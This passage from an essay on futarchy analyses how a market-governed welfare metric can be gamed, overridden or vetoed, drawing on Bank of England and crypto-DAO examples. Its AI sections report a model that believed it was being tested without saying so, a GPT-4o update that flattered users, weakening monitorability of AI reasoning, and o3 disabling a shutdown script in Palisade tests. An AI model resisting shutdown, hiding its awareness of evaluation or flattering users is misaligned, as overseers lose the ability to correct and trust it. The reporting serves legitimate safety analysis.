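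A government could ask them every year and publish the answers without letting any bet depend on them. Such a survey might be more trustworthy than W. According to Campbell's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant cite, the more a society uses a social indicator to make decisions, the more people corrupt it. *Issues with Futarchy*, Lizka's critical review for the research group Rethink Priorities, gives an example of how this could happen if the survey were part of W. Firms could run campaigns to change what people mean by feeling "well", so that someone who used to answer 5 out of 10 now answers 7. The published average would rise, and nobody could tell from it that people felt the same as before.

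Lizka also worries that a futarchy would leave the public with less of this independent information. Markets might replace pollsters, and traders who commissioned their own polls would keep the results to themselves, so several might pay for the same study.

### Why traders keep quiet

Hanson says prices "need not directly explain speculators' reasoning". He means this to reassure people who enjoy their illusions about politics that nobody would force them to hear what the traders think. Some traders couldn't explain their reasoning anyway. Hanson cites racetrack betting research that found the best bettors were skilled in ways they could not put into words.

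He also gives a reason to expect some openness. Once traders have bet as much as they can on a secret, they should want to reveal it, because they can sell at a profit after other people believe it. This works well for news about ports but badly for an exploit, because the bets make no profit if public anger stops the policy. Suppose a fund buys 10 million contracts on the childcare credit at $0.56 and expects W to be 0.58, so it makes $200,000 if the credit passes. If explaining the trade to a newspaper raised the chance of someone blocking the credit from 10% to 50%, doing so would cost the fund $80,000 in expected profit. The fund does better to announce, truthfully, that the credit will raise GDP by 4%, without explaining how.

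In a legislature, the sponsor of a bill usually has to argue for it aloud. The arguments may be insincere, but opponents can check them. Lizka makes a related point about sanity checks, while admitting that it is vague. When a bill has to pass through several very different institutions, each has a chance to notice something wrong, whereas a futarchy relies mainly on one institution. Constitutional courts and the veto market provide some further checks, but neither requires anyone to explain why a policy would raise W.

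Publishing traders' names would help a journalist see, for instance, that the firm that drafted the credit is also its biggest buyer. But it would scare off a civil servant who knows that her minister's favorite project will fail. In Hanson's example of a company that uses a market to decide whether to dismiss its chief executive, junior employees trade anonymously and the chief executive trades under his own name. That seems a sensible compromise, although it is harder to say who counts as an insider to a childcare credit. Hanson leaves open which offers and trades the public may see in a national futarchy. He would also let the markets approve a rule that only certain people may see the prices for military decisions. How much the public sees is therefore partly a policy choice.

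### Warnings before a bill passes

The best argument for publicity is that Kaufman found the childcare exploit in 2015 just by thinking about what GDP counts. He didn't need to observe a national futarchy or wait for a family to suffer. Hanson expects representatives to improve W in much the same way. They would need to be able to read the formula, because supporters of an amendment would point to real or hypothetical choices that the new definition gets right and the old one doesn't, and opponents would look for choices where the new one does worse.

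Publicity also makes absurd exploits easy to spot. Lizka's caricature is a law that makes people spend an hour a day handing each other $100 bills to raise GDP. (Gifts don't count toward GDP, so people would have to sell each other something.) Anyone who read that proposal would see that it was an exploit. The childcare credit is more dangerous because it looks like ordinary family policy.

For exploits of this kind, the veto market could provide a warning before the policy passes, even if every trader kept quiet. Suppose the credit trades three cents above the status quo under today's definition of W, but two cents below it under the definition that will apply in a year. Anyone can infer that traders expect representatives to change W in a way that makes the credit look worse than the status quo. But the warning appears only if traders expect representatives to recognize the problem within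 a year, so it can't reveal a harm that will take a decade to notice.

An unusually large price gap is a rougher signal. Suppose 5 in 1,000 proposals are exploits, and journalists investigate any proposal with a gap above ten cents. If half the exploits and 1% of the other proposals have gaps that large, the journalists will investigate about 12 of the 1,000 proposals and find two or three exploits. That is a good use of their time, but they will miss the other half of the exploits.

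They could also try to read everything. If each proposal runs to 200 pages, 1,000 proposals a year come to 200,000 pages. Someone reading 50 pages a day for 220 days gets through 11,000, so reading everything once would take about 18 people. A country could easily afford this, but reading might not be enough. Hanson would let a proposal name the person who will interpret it, and he acknowledges that an unclear proposal may be an attempt to slip in something that would fail if stated plainly. Lizka expects people to exploit vague wording more when money depends on it.

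Many decisions, such as whether to build a particular stadium, would go to lower-level markets and never appear as separate national proposals. Voters might study the general rule that set up such a market but ignore the hundreds of decisions that follow from it. Hanson also notes that monitoring new proposals takes people's time, and that the market's comparison of N with Q leaves this out because the time has already been spent by then. His proposal fee is meant to limit the number of proposals. How much people would read is a guess, but traders have the strongest reason to read closely, and they are looking for effects on W.

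### Publicity as help to exploiters

A published formula is also useful to people looking for its weak points. Suppose a firm that had to guess at the definition of W would get 5% of its proposals passed. With Hanson's illustrative $100,000 fee and tenfold refund, each proposal would return $50,000 on average, a loss of $50,000. If studying the formula raises the pass rate to 60%, each proposal returns $600,000 on average, a profit of $500,000. Honest proposers benefit from the formula too, but the refund doesn't depend on whether a proposal raised W by improving people's lives. Factories that earned carbon credits for destroying the waste gas HFC-23 also knew exactly what the scheme would pay for.

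Manheim and Garrabrant describe a case in which an outsider decides what to select for after seeing the regulator's metric. Let X again be the error in a proposal's score, and let P be the firm's profit if the proposal passes. The firm ranks its drafts by

P × X.

If errors are as often negative as positive, this ranking has no overall correlation with profit. A draft with a big loss and a big negative error ranks as high as one with a big profit and a big positive error. But the market tends to reject drafts with big negative errors, because they score badly on W. Most of the drafts that pass make the firm money through a flaw in the metric. The firm can get this result by choosing which drafts to submit, without manipulating any prices.

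Keeping the formula secret wouldn't solve this, because traders can't forecast a number whose definition they don't know. Hanson mentions a suggestion by Peter McCluskey that would keep part of the test unknown. Private groups would propose welfare formulas. Juries or legislators would later judge a random sample of hypothetical choices between national outcomes, and the official formula would be the one traders expected to match those judgments most often. This would give people a reason to look for flaws in a formula before anyone exploited them. The formula in force would still be public, though, and a flaw that rarely affected the sampled choices could survive.

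### Looking inside an AI

Many AI models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, while they work on a task. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) called this a unique opportunity for safety, because people can read the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warned that this method misses some misbehavior and that later design decisions could weaken it.

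Researchers can also study a model's internal states. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal state in words, and a third model to reconstruct the state from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain much of the information in the original. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

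Such tools fall far short of fully explaining how a model works. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar change, partly because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down.

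Even so, a developer may learn more about the reasons behind a model's output than anyone can learn about the reasons behind a market price. If a model had drafted the childcare credit, its written reasoning might include a remark that parents would hate it. Thousands of traders may have had the same thought, but nobody can look that up or infer it from the $0.58 price.

This advantage is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by the institute's researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, found that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the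 model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor but better aligned, with about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI has other evidence for better alignment. But in general, a drop in flags is weaker evidence of improvement when the model is harder to monitor, much as a rise in W is weaker evidence when a policy may have affected how agencies measure it.

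Outsiders see less of a model's reasoning than developers do. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic can show customers a model's reasoning in full, in summary or not at all, while OpenAI shows only summaries. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) chose five indicators that developers should disclose, including how readable the reasoning is and how well it matches what the model computed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each left at least one undisclosed. A futarchy is more transparent, since anyone can check the formula and the prices, and publishing them gets no harder as traders become more skilled.

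In both cases, somebody also has to look for the failure. Davies and Bearman mention a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI has said its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor wasn't running at the time.

### Early and late warnings

Publicity gives the earliest warning of causal Goodhart, in which a policy raises W by means that don't improve welfare. People can often work out how this would happen from the formula and the proposal, as Kaufman did. Some cases are harder to spot. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two school tests whose scores are normally correlated. If a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills, scores on both can rise while the correlation weakens. Nobody has falsified anything, and people can see the change only from later results.

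People can allow for regressional Goodhart before any policy passes if the agencies publish how noisy W is. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest kind to beat and suggests using Bayes' rule. Readers can use the rule to lower a winner's score, as in the earlier example with ten proposals, but they still won't know which policies were lucky.

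With adversarial Goodhart, publicity helps readers catch obvious exploits early, but subtle ones are more likely to get through. Suppose firms submit five obvious exploits and five subtle ones, and readers catch 90% of the obvious ones but only 10% of the subtle ones. On average, five get through, and 90% of those are subtle. Because the formula is public, firms can also keep submitting new exploits. Most exploits that become law are therefore ones that people discover through their effects, perhaps years later.

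Extremal Goodhart is likely to be noticed last. *Embedded Agency* notes that it is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because it involves a sharp change in behavior. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was built for. Its readings in lighter winds do not reveal the problem.

A gradual change can be almost as hard to see. Suppose the welfare gain from moving a share s of all childcare into paid work is s − s². At 10%, the gain is 0.09, while a straight line fitted to the earliest data gives 0.10, a difference that a survey could easily miss. The gain peaks at 50% and falls to zero at 100%, where the line gives 1. GDP rises throughout, the traders forecast it correctly, and each new bill extends a policy that seems to have worked. The first clear public sign of trouble would probably come from a survey of parents, some time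 after the country had passed 50%.

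## Can voters stop a bad policy before the harm is done?

Suppose a survey shows that the childcare credit has made most parents unhappier, and a majority of voters want to get rid of it. How soon they can do that depends on which overrides they and their representatives have. They might be able to block a policy before it takes effect, reverse it later, or change the metric so the markets no longer favor it.

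### Three kinds of override

Each kind of override works only if people notice a problem, agree on a response, have the authority to carry it out, and act in time.

| Override | Notice | Agreement | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one decision | Someone foresees the harm from the proposal | A few officials or judges may be enough | A power to refuse what the markets approve | Days or weeks |
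| Reverse it later | People see the harm and trace it to the policy | A majority, often against firms that now depend on the policy | A power to repeal | Months or years, while the harm continues |
| Change the metric | People work out what W leaves out | A majority, both on what to add and on its weight | A power to define W | Months or years, but one change can stop many exploits |

Hanson gives representatives only the power to change the metric, W. Courts can block policies that violate constitutional rights, but the legislature can't reject the childcare credit or repeal it by an ordinary vote. It has to amend W, and then someone has to propose the repeal and wait for the markets to approve it.

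Representatives might try a shortcut, such as adding a term to W that subtracts 0.1 if the country has a tax credit for childcare. Hanson anticipates this with an example in which representatives who want a certain road add a large reward for building it to the definition of welfare. He would let courts strike down such definitions, and says that if the courts failed, the country would at worst return to something like familiar democracy. That might reassure a voter who is worried about exploits.

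Repeal also has to clear the margin that keeps noisy prices from changing the law, so the margin protects old exploits too. Suppose representatives add home production to W, and traders now think the credit lowers W from 0.58 to 0.57. Repeal would gain one cent, but the margin is two cents, so the credit stays even though it would not have passed under the new definition.

A futarchy should be much better than a legislature at reversing ordinary mistakes. If traders learn that they overestimated the port plan, they can profit right away by supporting its cancellation, and Hanson expects the advice to change at that moment. Legislatures can be very slow, and people tend to leave a policy alone once it becomes law. *How long do policy changes matter* tracks more than 800 state policies that Americans voted on in close referendums since 1900. Narrowly passing a policy, instead of narrowly rejecting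 it, raised the chance that it was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. So if 20% of the narrowly rejected policies were in force after 40 years, more than 60% of the narrowly approved ones would be. Many of these policies may have been good, but the votes were close, so popularity at the time can't explain the difference.

Correcting exploits depends on the democratic part of a futarchy. Hanson suggests that this part could reasonably be slower and less expert than today's legislatures, since values may change more slowly than beliefs about policy. That makes sense if representatives only have to keep up with changing values, but they also have to find mistakes in W, and proposers are paid to find them first.

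### The veto market

Hanson concedes that changing the metric may be too slow to prevent harm from decisions that are hard to undo. He therefore adds a veto market, in which traders evaluate a policy by the definition of welfare that will apply later, for example in a year.

Suppose the childcare credit adds 1% to W under today's definition. Traders see an 80% chance that representatives will count home production within a year, in which case the effect will be −0.5%. The expected change under next year's definition is

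0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × (−0.5%) = −0.2%.

If trading is heavy enough for a difference of 0.1% to count as clear, the market vetoes the credit. The correction lag is then zero, because the credit never takes effect. The veto reduces the total damage rather than just delaying it, even if the representatives haven't changed anything yet.

But the veto depends on a political forecast. If p is the chance of the amendment, the expected change is 1% − 1.5% × p, so a clear veto requires p to be above about 73%. The childcare firms can save the credit without defeating the amendment. If their lobbying lowers its chance from 80% to 70%, the expected change is −0.05%, which is too small for a veto.

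Suppose traders are sure that voters will eventually recognize the problem, but see only a 30% chance that representatives will act within a year. The expected change is then +0.55%, and the credit passes. Hanson leaves the length of the delay open, so a country could choose five years. But traders would find it harder to predict the definition five years from now, and representatives would have more chances to block good policies because of passing fashions.

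A partial correction may not be enough either. If representatives will count home production at only half its market price, the credit's effect under the new definition is +0.25%. Even if the amendment has an 80% chance of passing, the expected change is +0.4%. The veto also misses harms that nobody has thought of, exploits too small to reach the margin, and policies that change what representatives will later care about.

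Hanson mentions as a drawback that the veto may give more power to representatives who have private information about coming changes to the definition. The chair of the committee that decides on home production knows more about p than any trader, and she can also change p. If she announces that she will push for W to count damage to coastal views, and traders believe her, the market may veto the port plan without any vote. Representatives thus regain some of the power to block single decisions that they lose under the rest of the design. They could use it to block exploits or to extract favors from a port company.

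One could go further and have, say, a jury decide after ten years how far W had overstated the country's welfare. The exchange could then reduce the payouts accordingly. If traders expected the jury to recognize an exploit, they would have a reason to avoid it even if representatives never amended the formula. But they would have to wait ten years for their money, and people with large bets would have a strong reason to bribe or threaten the jurors.

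### Prices when people expect an override

Voters might want a stronger safeguard, such as the power to stop any policy that goes badly. But traders would expect them to use it, and that would affect the prices that determine which policies pass.

Suppose W is 0.58 under the status quo. Policy N would bring W to 0.70 in a good state of the world. In an equally likely bad state, officials would override the policy, and W would be 0.42 by the time they had cleaned up. The true average under N is 0.56, so the country should reject it.

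Now suppose the exchange treats an override like a rejection and cancels all bets on N. A trader's bet then counts only if the outcome is good, so she pays up to $0.70. N appears to be 12 cents better than the status quo and passes, although it makes the country worse off on average. The price would still be $0.70 if the bad state led to 0.20 instead of 0.42, because the exchange cancels the bets whenever the outcome is bad.

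This is the same bias as in the two-coin example. Hanson attributes that bias to news that arrives between the price and the decision. An override after trading makes the adoption of N provisional, and the real decision comes later. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* traces the general worry to *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post with an example about a presidential election.

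A proposer can exploit this bias. In an example from *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, someone asks a DAO for $600,000 to run a growth campaign. The campaign is worth $1.2 million if it includes joint marketing with a major exchange, which has a 20% chance of happening, and $100,000 otherwise. On average, the DAO would lose $280,000 by funding it. But if traders will learn about the exchange before the decision, the proposal will mostly pass when the news is good, so its contracts can trade high enough for it to pass. The calculation is deliberately simplified and overstates the effect, but the bias still gives proposers a reason to add uncertainty to their plans. An override that cancels bets would give them the same reason.

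#### Letting the bets stand

The remedy is to let the bets on N stand after an override. A contract then pays W whatever officials do, so it is worth $0.70 in the good state and $0.42 in the bad one. Traders pay $0.56, and N fails. If q is the chance of an override, the two prices are

- bets cancelled: W if officials leave the policy alone
- bets stand: (1 − q) × (W if left alone) + q × (W after an override).

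Under the first rule, but not the second, the exchange also has to decide what counts as an override. For example, if the legislature cuts the childcare credit in half, the exchange has to decide whether the bets still stand.

The country can no longer tell from the price whether the policy itself is good. A second policy, M, would bring W to 0.62 if officials left it alone, but traders see a 50% chance that nervous officials will override it needlessly and bring W down to 0.50. M therefore also trades at $0.56, two cents below the status quo, even though the first policy is dangerous and M is a good policy that officials may spoil.

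Additional markets could help by estimating the chance of an override, W without one, and W with one. The prices for W would be 0.70 without an override and 0.42 with one for N, compared with 0.62 and 0.50 for M. But nobody could tell from these prices whether the override of N had caused the low score or had prevented a W of 0.30.

Another problem arises if officials use the price to decide when to step in. Suppose they override a policy whenever its price falls below $0.50, and the policy would give a W of 0.45 if left alone and 0.57 if overridden. If the price is $0.45, officials will step in, so the contracts are worth $0.57 and traders buy them. If the price is $0.50 or above, officials won't step in, so the contracts are worth only $0.45 and traders sell. No price matches what the contracts are worth at that price. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010)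 analyzes this kind of problem for bank supervisors and company directors who watch share prices. It finds that prices adjust to the expected action and may become less revealing, and that the market's information and the officials' own information complement each other. Officials in a futarchy would therefore benefit from running their own surveys, which would let them act on an exploit whatever the price was.

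Successful overrides can also weaken traders' incentive to investigate whether a policy will do harm. Suppose Maria can pay $100 for a study that will tell her whether N is headed for the good state or the bad one, and she can trade 1,000 contracts. Without overrides, W is 0.30 in the bad state, N trades at $0.50, and she makes $200 by learning of the bad state early and selling. If an override raises W in the bad state to 0.42, N trades at $0.56 and she makes $140. If it raises W to 0.58, N trades at $0.64 and she makes $60. Her gains from learning of the good state shrink by the same amounts, so in the last case the study isn't worth $100. This fits a result in *Government intervention and information aggregation* (2014) that speculators may have less incentive to trade on what they know when a government learns from prices before it takes corrective action. According to the same paper,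 transparency can reduce that incentive further.

These effects are all small if overrides are rare. With a 5% chance of the bad state, N's true average is 0.686. Cancelling the bets raises its price to $0.70, an error of 1.4 cents, which is less than the margin. But traders will think an override is likely for the policies that voters most need to be able to stop.

#### Scheduled reviews and officials who bet

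Hanson also recommends dealing with uncertain timing by splitting a decision into steps and running a new market just before each. New markets on N could thus run a year after its adoption, when everyone knows the state of the world. In the bad state, the prices would be 0.42 for repeal and 0.30 for keeping N, so N would be repealed. If the original bets stood, their price would reflect the possibility of repeal, and no official would have to override anything.

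Such reviews would make the country better at dropping policies that lower W, but they wouldn't help with the childcare credit, because it raises W. Stopping an exploit requires a judgment from outside the metric, so voters can't delegate that judgment to a market that pays out on the metric. Blocking a policy on that basis may distort prices less, though. If angry parents are just as likely to block the credit in good times as in bad ones, cancelling the bets doesn't selectively remove bad outcomes.

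People who can override a decision will also be tempted to bet on it. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of Robyn Denholm, the chair of Tesla's board, who might bet in markets about firing Elon Musk and then make whichever choice wins her bets. Overcoming Bias recommends letting decision makers trade if the market doesn't directly decide, because their trades put what they know into the price. A country could instead ban officials from trading and ask them to publish their reasons and evidence, but they might leave something out.

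### Giving someone the power to refuse

The power to block proposals can be useful even if W measures welfare perfectly. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes a company that provides liquidity to a DAO by standing ready to buy and sell the DAO's token. The company asks for a $500,000 renewal grant, although its services are worth only $100,000. Traders expect the token to be worth 0.99 if the grant passes and 1.00 if it fails, so the proposal should fail.

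The company then threatens to withdraw its liquidity if it doesn't get the money. Traders believe it, and the token's price given rejection falls to 0.965. The DAO requires a lead of 2%, so the price given approval must be at least 0.965 × 1.02 = 0.984. It is 0.99, so the grant passes. Hanson doubts that a saboteur could make such a threat credible, but a supplier that can legally stop supplying can make a credible threat from the start.

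The prices in this example are correct, since paying is better than suffering the withdrawal. But a DAO known never to pay would do better, because nobody would bother to threaten it. A person with a veto can commit to never paying, but the decision rule can't, because it only compares paying with suffering the withdrawal.

A reader of the essay replied that traders would expect further demands. After a similar concession by his own organization, he would discount its token by 5–10%, not just the 1–2% lost directly. If traders priced the token at 0.93 given approval, the markets would reject the grant. The author answered that the markets apply the same rule to each new proposal, so paying once doesn't weaken the rule for next time. The reader's argument seems plausible where a payment attracts imitators, but it requires traders to predict future extortion correctly.

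The essay concludes that a DAO can't yet run safely without human reviewers to reject threats, vague contracts and proposals that withhold important facts. It also acknowledges that the reviewers could pass harmful proposals of their own and block the proposals meant to undo them. A country would face the same problem, with more at stake.

The legislature could do the reviewing. It would pass bills as it does now, and the markets could only veto them. Legislators with children of their own would then have to approve an exploit before any trader saw it. But the country would miss every good policy that legislators reject out of ignorance, and Hanson invented futarchy largely to get those policies adopted.

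### A power that nobody has used

The Bank of England provides some evidence of how officials treat a power to override experts. Its division of labor resembles a futarchy's. The government sets a measurable goal, 2% inflation, and a committee of unelected experts chooses interest rates to reach it. Hanson suggests monetary policy as an early use for decision markets because people mostly agree about the outcomes they want and disagree about how to get them.

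When Parliament gave the Bank this independence in 1998, it kept an override. Under section 19 of the Bank of England Act, reproduced in *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), the Treasury may direct the Bank on monetary policy after consulting its governor, if the Treasury is satisfied that this is required "in the public interest and by extreme economic circumstances". The order lapses after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approve it, and it can last no more than three months. While it is in force, the law suspends the Bank's duty to maintain price stability.

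As of January 2025, the Treasury had never used this power, according to Salib and Ghazaleh (2025), in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*. In a written answer in UKPOL's *Lord Barnett* (2014), the minister Lord Newby said that the Treasury had not used it even in the worst financial crisis in generations. Gordon Brown, the finance minister who introduced the law, had expected the power "to be exercised rarely, if at all".

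Ministers may have been disciplined, keeping the power for an emergency that never came. Or using it may have become so unthinkable that they wouldn't do so even if the country needed it. We can't tell which from the record alone. Suppose disciplined ministers would find a good reason to use the power in 2% of years, while ministers held back by inertia would use it in 0.2% of years. The chance of 27 years without use is then 58% with discipline and 95% with inertia. If the two explanations were equally likely at first, those 27 years raise the chance of inertia to only 62%.

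What ministers have said is more informative. The Bank of England Act of 1946 gives the Treasury a very broad power to direct the Bank, though since 1998 that power has excluded monetary policy. During the financial crisis, the finance minister Alistair Darling asked his officials whether he could use it to make the Bank supply money to the markets. According to the House of Lords *Financial Services Bill Debate* (Hansard, 2012), Darling wrote that this might have been legal but that a public row with the Bank's governor would have been "disastrous". He held back because using the power would have caused a crisis of its own.

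In the same debate, Baroness Noakes offered a more favorable explanation. She said ministers rarely use general powers of direction because such powers work mainly as threats. Lord Peston pointed out that a finance minister can always tell the governor in private that he is a bit worried about a decision. An unused override might therefore still have an effect. But a threat only works if people believe it, and Lord Sassoon, speaking for the government, called the 1946 power a "nuclear option" and found it difficult to imagine when anyone might use it. His government responded with a narrower power for crises in which public money is at risk. It covers only specific crisis tools, so that using it wouldn't look like a judgment on the Bank's competence.

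The evidence of inertia is weaker for section 19. Salib and Ghazaleh find no sign that anyone considered using it in 2007 and 2008. Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the prime minister, told Parliament that officials had talked early in the Covid pandemic about needing emergency powers to make the Bank buy government debt. The finance minister denied that he or Treasury officials had attended meetings about this. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said he had heard no such discussion, and that suspending the goal of price stability would be "a catastrophic mistake". Perhaps nobody needed section 19 in either crisis, but it would clearly take a lot to make anyone use it.

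The condition of "extreme economic circumstances" also excludes most of the harms that matter here. When members of Parliament pressed for examples in 1997, the responsible minister didn't think Britain's chaotic exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992 would have qualified. She thought something like the Gulf War, with its effect on oil supplies, might. A slow decline in the time parents spend with their children would not qualify.

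British governments have routinely changed the Bank's instructions. At least once a year, the finance minister sends the Bank a letter setting out its objectives. In 2013, the letter began to allow for trade-offs in how the Bank returns inflation to its target after exceptional shocks. In March 2021, the letter's description of the government's economic strategy mentioned the transition to net zero emissions for the first time. Parliament doesn't have to approve these letters, and because one is due every year, sending it doesn't signal a crisis. Changing a goal outright takes longer. Salib and Ghazaleh note that New Zealand's central bank pursued price stability alone from 1989 until 2019, when a Labour government gave employment equal weight. A new government reversed this in 2023.

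A futarchy could copy the yearly letter by setting a date each year on which representatives must revise W or confirm it. This would also help the veto market, since traders would know when the next revision was due. The futarchy could also copy the time limit in section 19. If representatives could suspend an approved policy for three months, they would have time to amend W without gaining a permanent veto. However, both are modest changes borrowed from a single institution, and its letters have mostly made small adjustments and never had to repair a goal that experts were exploiting.

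Politicians unhappy with a central bank may also prefer to change who makes its decisions. City AM's *Reform UK* reports that Tice, of the party Reform UK, suggested putting one or two Treasury officials on the Bank's rate-setting committee. In a futarchy, the equivalent would be changing who may trade, which could make the markets' forecasts worse without fixing the flaws in W.

### Shutting down and retraining an AI

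Developers have similar ways to correct an AI system. They can block a single action, for example by requiring a person's approval before the system deletes files. They can also withdraw a model, or change the reward and retrain it. As of 2026, they can do all of this with models that run on computers they control, usually much faster than a country can repeal a law.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that made it flatter its users. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. It said the training had relied more on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed a sensible measure but probably favored flattery. Some testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the metrics looked good and OpenAI went ahead. Hundreds of millions of people used the system with this misspecified reward, and OpenAI took a few days to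 notice and act, whereas the childcare credit lasted three years.

OpenAI could act quickly because it needed no majority and still had the previous model. It could restore the old system exactly by copying back a stored file, whereas repealing the credit doesn't undo the commitments that parents and firms have made in the meantime. Kaufman's commenters saw the chance to intervene as an advantage of futarchy, but a developer is better placed than voters to intervene when the fault is an ordinary one and it still controls the model.

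A short lag can allow a lot of harm if a system is heavily used. If a fault damages one conversation in 10,000 and a model has 100 million conversations a day, it will damage 30,000 conversations in three days. Switching models doesn't undo what users did on bad advice. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can withdraw the model because anyone can keep a copy.

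Retraining a model is also less reliable than amending W, which redirects the markets at once. A new reward changes how the model behaves on the training examples, but its developers still have to find out how it behaves elsewhere. Some models also interfere with shutdown, which a decision rule would not do. In artificial tests by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The model could not have stopped OpenAI from switching it off.

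Withdrawing GPT-4o's update also caused little disruption, because OpenAI had an equally useful model ready to replace it. If hospitals and payment systems had depended on the new version, OpenAI might have hesitated for much the same reason Darling did.

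## What has happened when real institutions pursued a single number?

No country has tried futarchy, so nobody knows how long a real electorate would take to get rid of the childcare credit. But some organizations that manage cryptocurrency have used decision markets to choose how to spend their money, and a United Nations program spent years paying factories by a fixed formula. The crypto organizations have tested whether markets can choose well by a given metric. The UN program is better evidence of how people manipulate a number once payments depend on it, and of how long it takes to stop them.

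### Optimism's grants

The cryptocurrency network Optimism gives grants in its own token, OP, to projects that it hopes will attract users. In spring 2025, it compared two ways of choosing them. A decision market and the network's Grants Council each picked five projects from the same list of 22, and the chosen projects were to receive 100,000 OP each. The metric was growth in total value locked over the 84 days from March 20 to June 12. Total value locked is the dollar value of the cryptocurrency that people have deposited with a project, and Optimism counted only deposits on the Superchain, its group of linked blockchains.

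Forecasters didn't risk any money. Optimism gave them play tokens, with extra tokens for people who had already helped govern the network. It promised OP to the most successful forecasters. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 430 forecasters and 5,898 trades, after the organizers removed 4,122 suspected bots. Almost nine in ten forecasters were new to Optimism's governance.

The market and the Council agreed on two projects, Rocket Pool and SuperForm. Deposits in the market's five picks grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the Council's five. Most of this lead came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the Council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. Since the two lists differed by only three projects, luck could easily have produced this result. The market's list included the two projects that grew most, but also the worst performer on either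 list.

The market's top forecast was $59 million of growth for Rocket Pool, but Rocket Pool's deposits on the Superchain stayed at zero. Rocket Pool issues a token that people can deposit with other projects, and it was trying to bring more of that token to the Superchain. But the metric counted only deposits with Rocket Pool itself, and Optimism thinks people confused the two. Hanson expects traders to read the definition of W closely because their profits depend on it, but here the top forecast was for a number that the project wasn't trying to raise. The Council ranked Rocket Pool second, so its members didn't catch the problem either.

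The five winning forecasts totaled about $239 million, but actual growth was about $31 million. Choosing the highest scorers always leads to some disappointment, as with the ten proposals, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the market overestimated the other projects too. Optimism suggests that forecasters guessed high because they had nothing to lose. It also suggests that the play money in the markets at the start may have anchored the forecasts, and that some people may have traded to win grants for particular projects.

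A market that overestimates every project equally can still rank them correctly. But the forecasts were very close. The fifth and sixth projects both had forecasts of about $41.2 million, and a difference of less than 0.1% decided which one got the grant.

#### Asset prices and attribution

People deposit cryptocurrency, but the metric values it in dollars. Suppose a project holds 10,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether at $2,000 each. If depositors withdraw 1,000 ether while the price rises to $2,600, the project's score still rises from $20 million to $23.4 million.

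Something like this seems to have happened with Balancer & Beets, the market's best pick. In *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, a representative of the Grants Council objected that the project's deposits had fallen when measured in ether. The Council had given the project a low score because it used its OP inefficiently. The metric left out efficiency, so the Council's score looked wrong when judged by it.

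Projects can also grow without help from a grant. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* tested for this by comparing projects just above and just below the funding cutoff, which should be much alike except that only those above it received grants. Across 8,514 daily observations, grants at first seemed to speed up growth, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysts accounted for each project's earlier growth. Only five projects received grants, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

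Optimism made this problem likely by asking forecasters how much a project would grow with a grant, rather than how much more it would grow than without one. Suppose project A will gain $40 million either way, while project B will gain $15 million with a grant and $5 million without. The grant would go to A, where it adds nothing, instead of B, where it would add $10 million. Hanson's rule avoids this mistake by adding a second market for each project to forecast its growth without a grant.

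The Council may also have been a poor comparison. One member wrote that the Council normally judges detailed plans but had received little more than names on a spreadsheet. The member suggested comparing the market with a random choice instead. Optimism replied that the Council had been free to run its usual application process.

For the next round, Optimism recommended real money, more projects, a longer measurement period, clearer wording and a metric less affected by outside forces. Uniswap, which runs a cryptocurrency exchange and was Optimism's partner in the experiment, prepared a version with real money and a different question. The Council's representative wanted futarchy participants to explain how projects would use their OP, which would bring back part of the human review that the market was supposed to replace.

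The experiment provides little evidence about exploits, because choosing five of 22 projects once, for 84 days, puts very little optimization pressure on a metric. It mostly shows that a market can pick successful projects about as well as a committee can while being badly wrong about how successful they will be.

### Token prices as the metric

Some crypto organizations use decision markets with real money. Their metric is usually the price of their own token, an arrangement that *Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025) calls asset-price futarchy. On MetaDAO, a leading platform for this, a proposal passes if the token trades at least 3% higher given approval than given rejection, according to Bankless' *The Beauty of Futarchy*. Both prices are averages over the whole trading period, so a brief spike isn't enough to pass a proposal.

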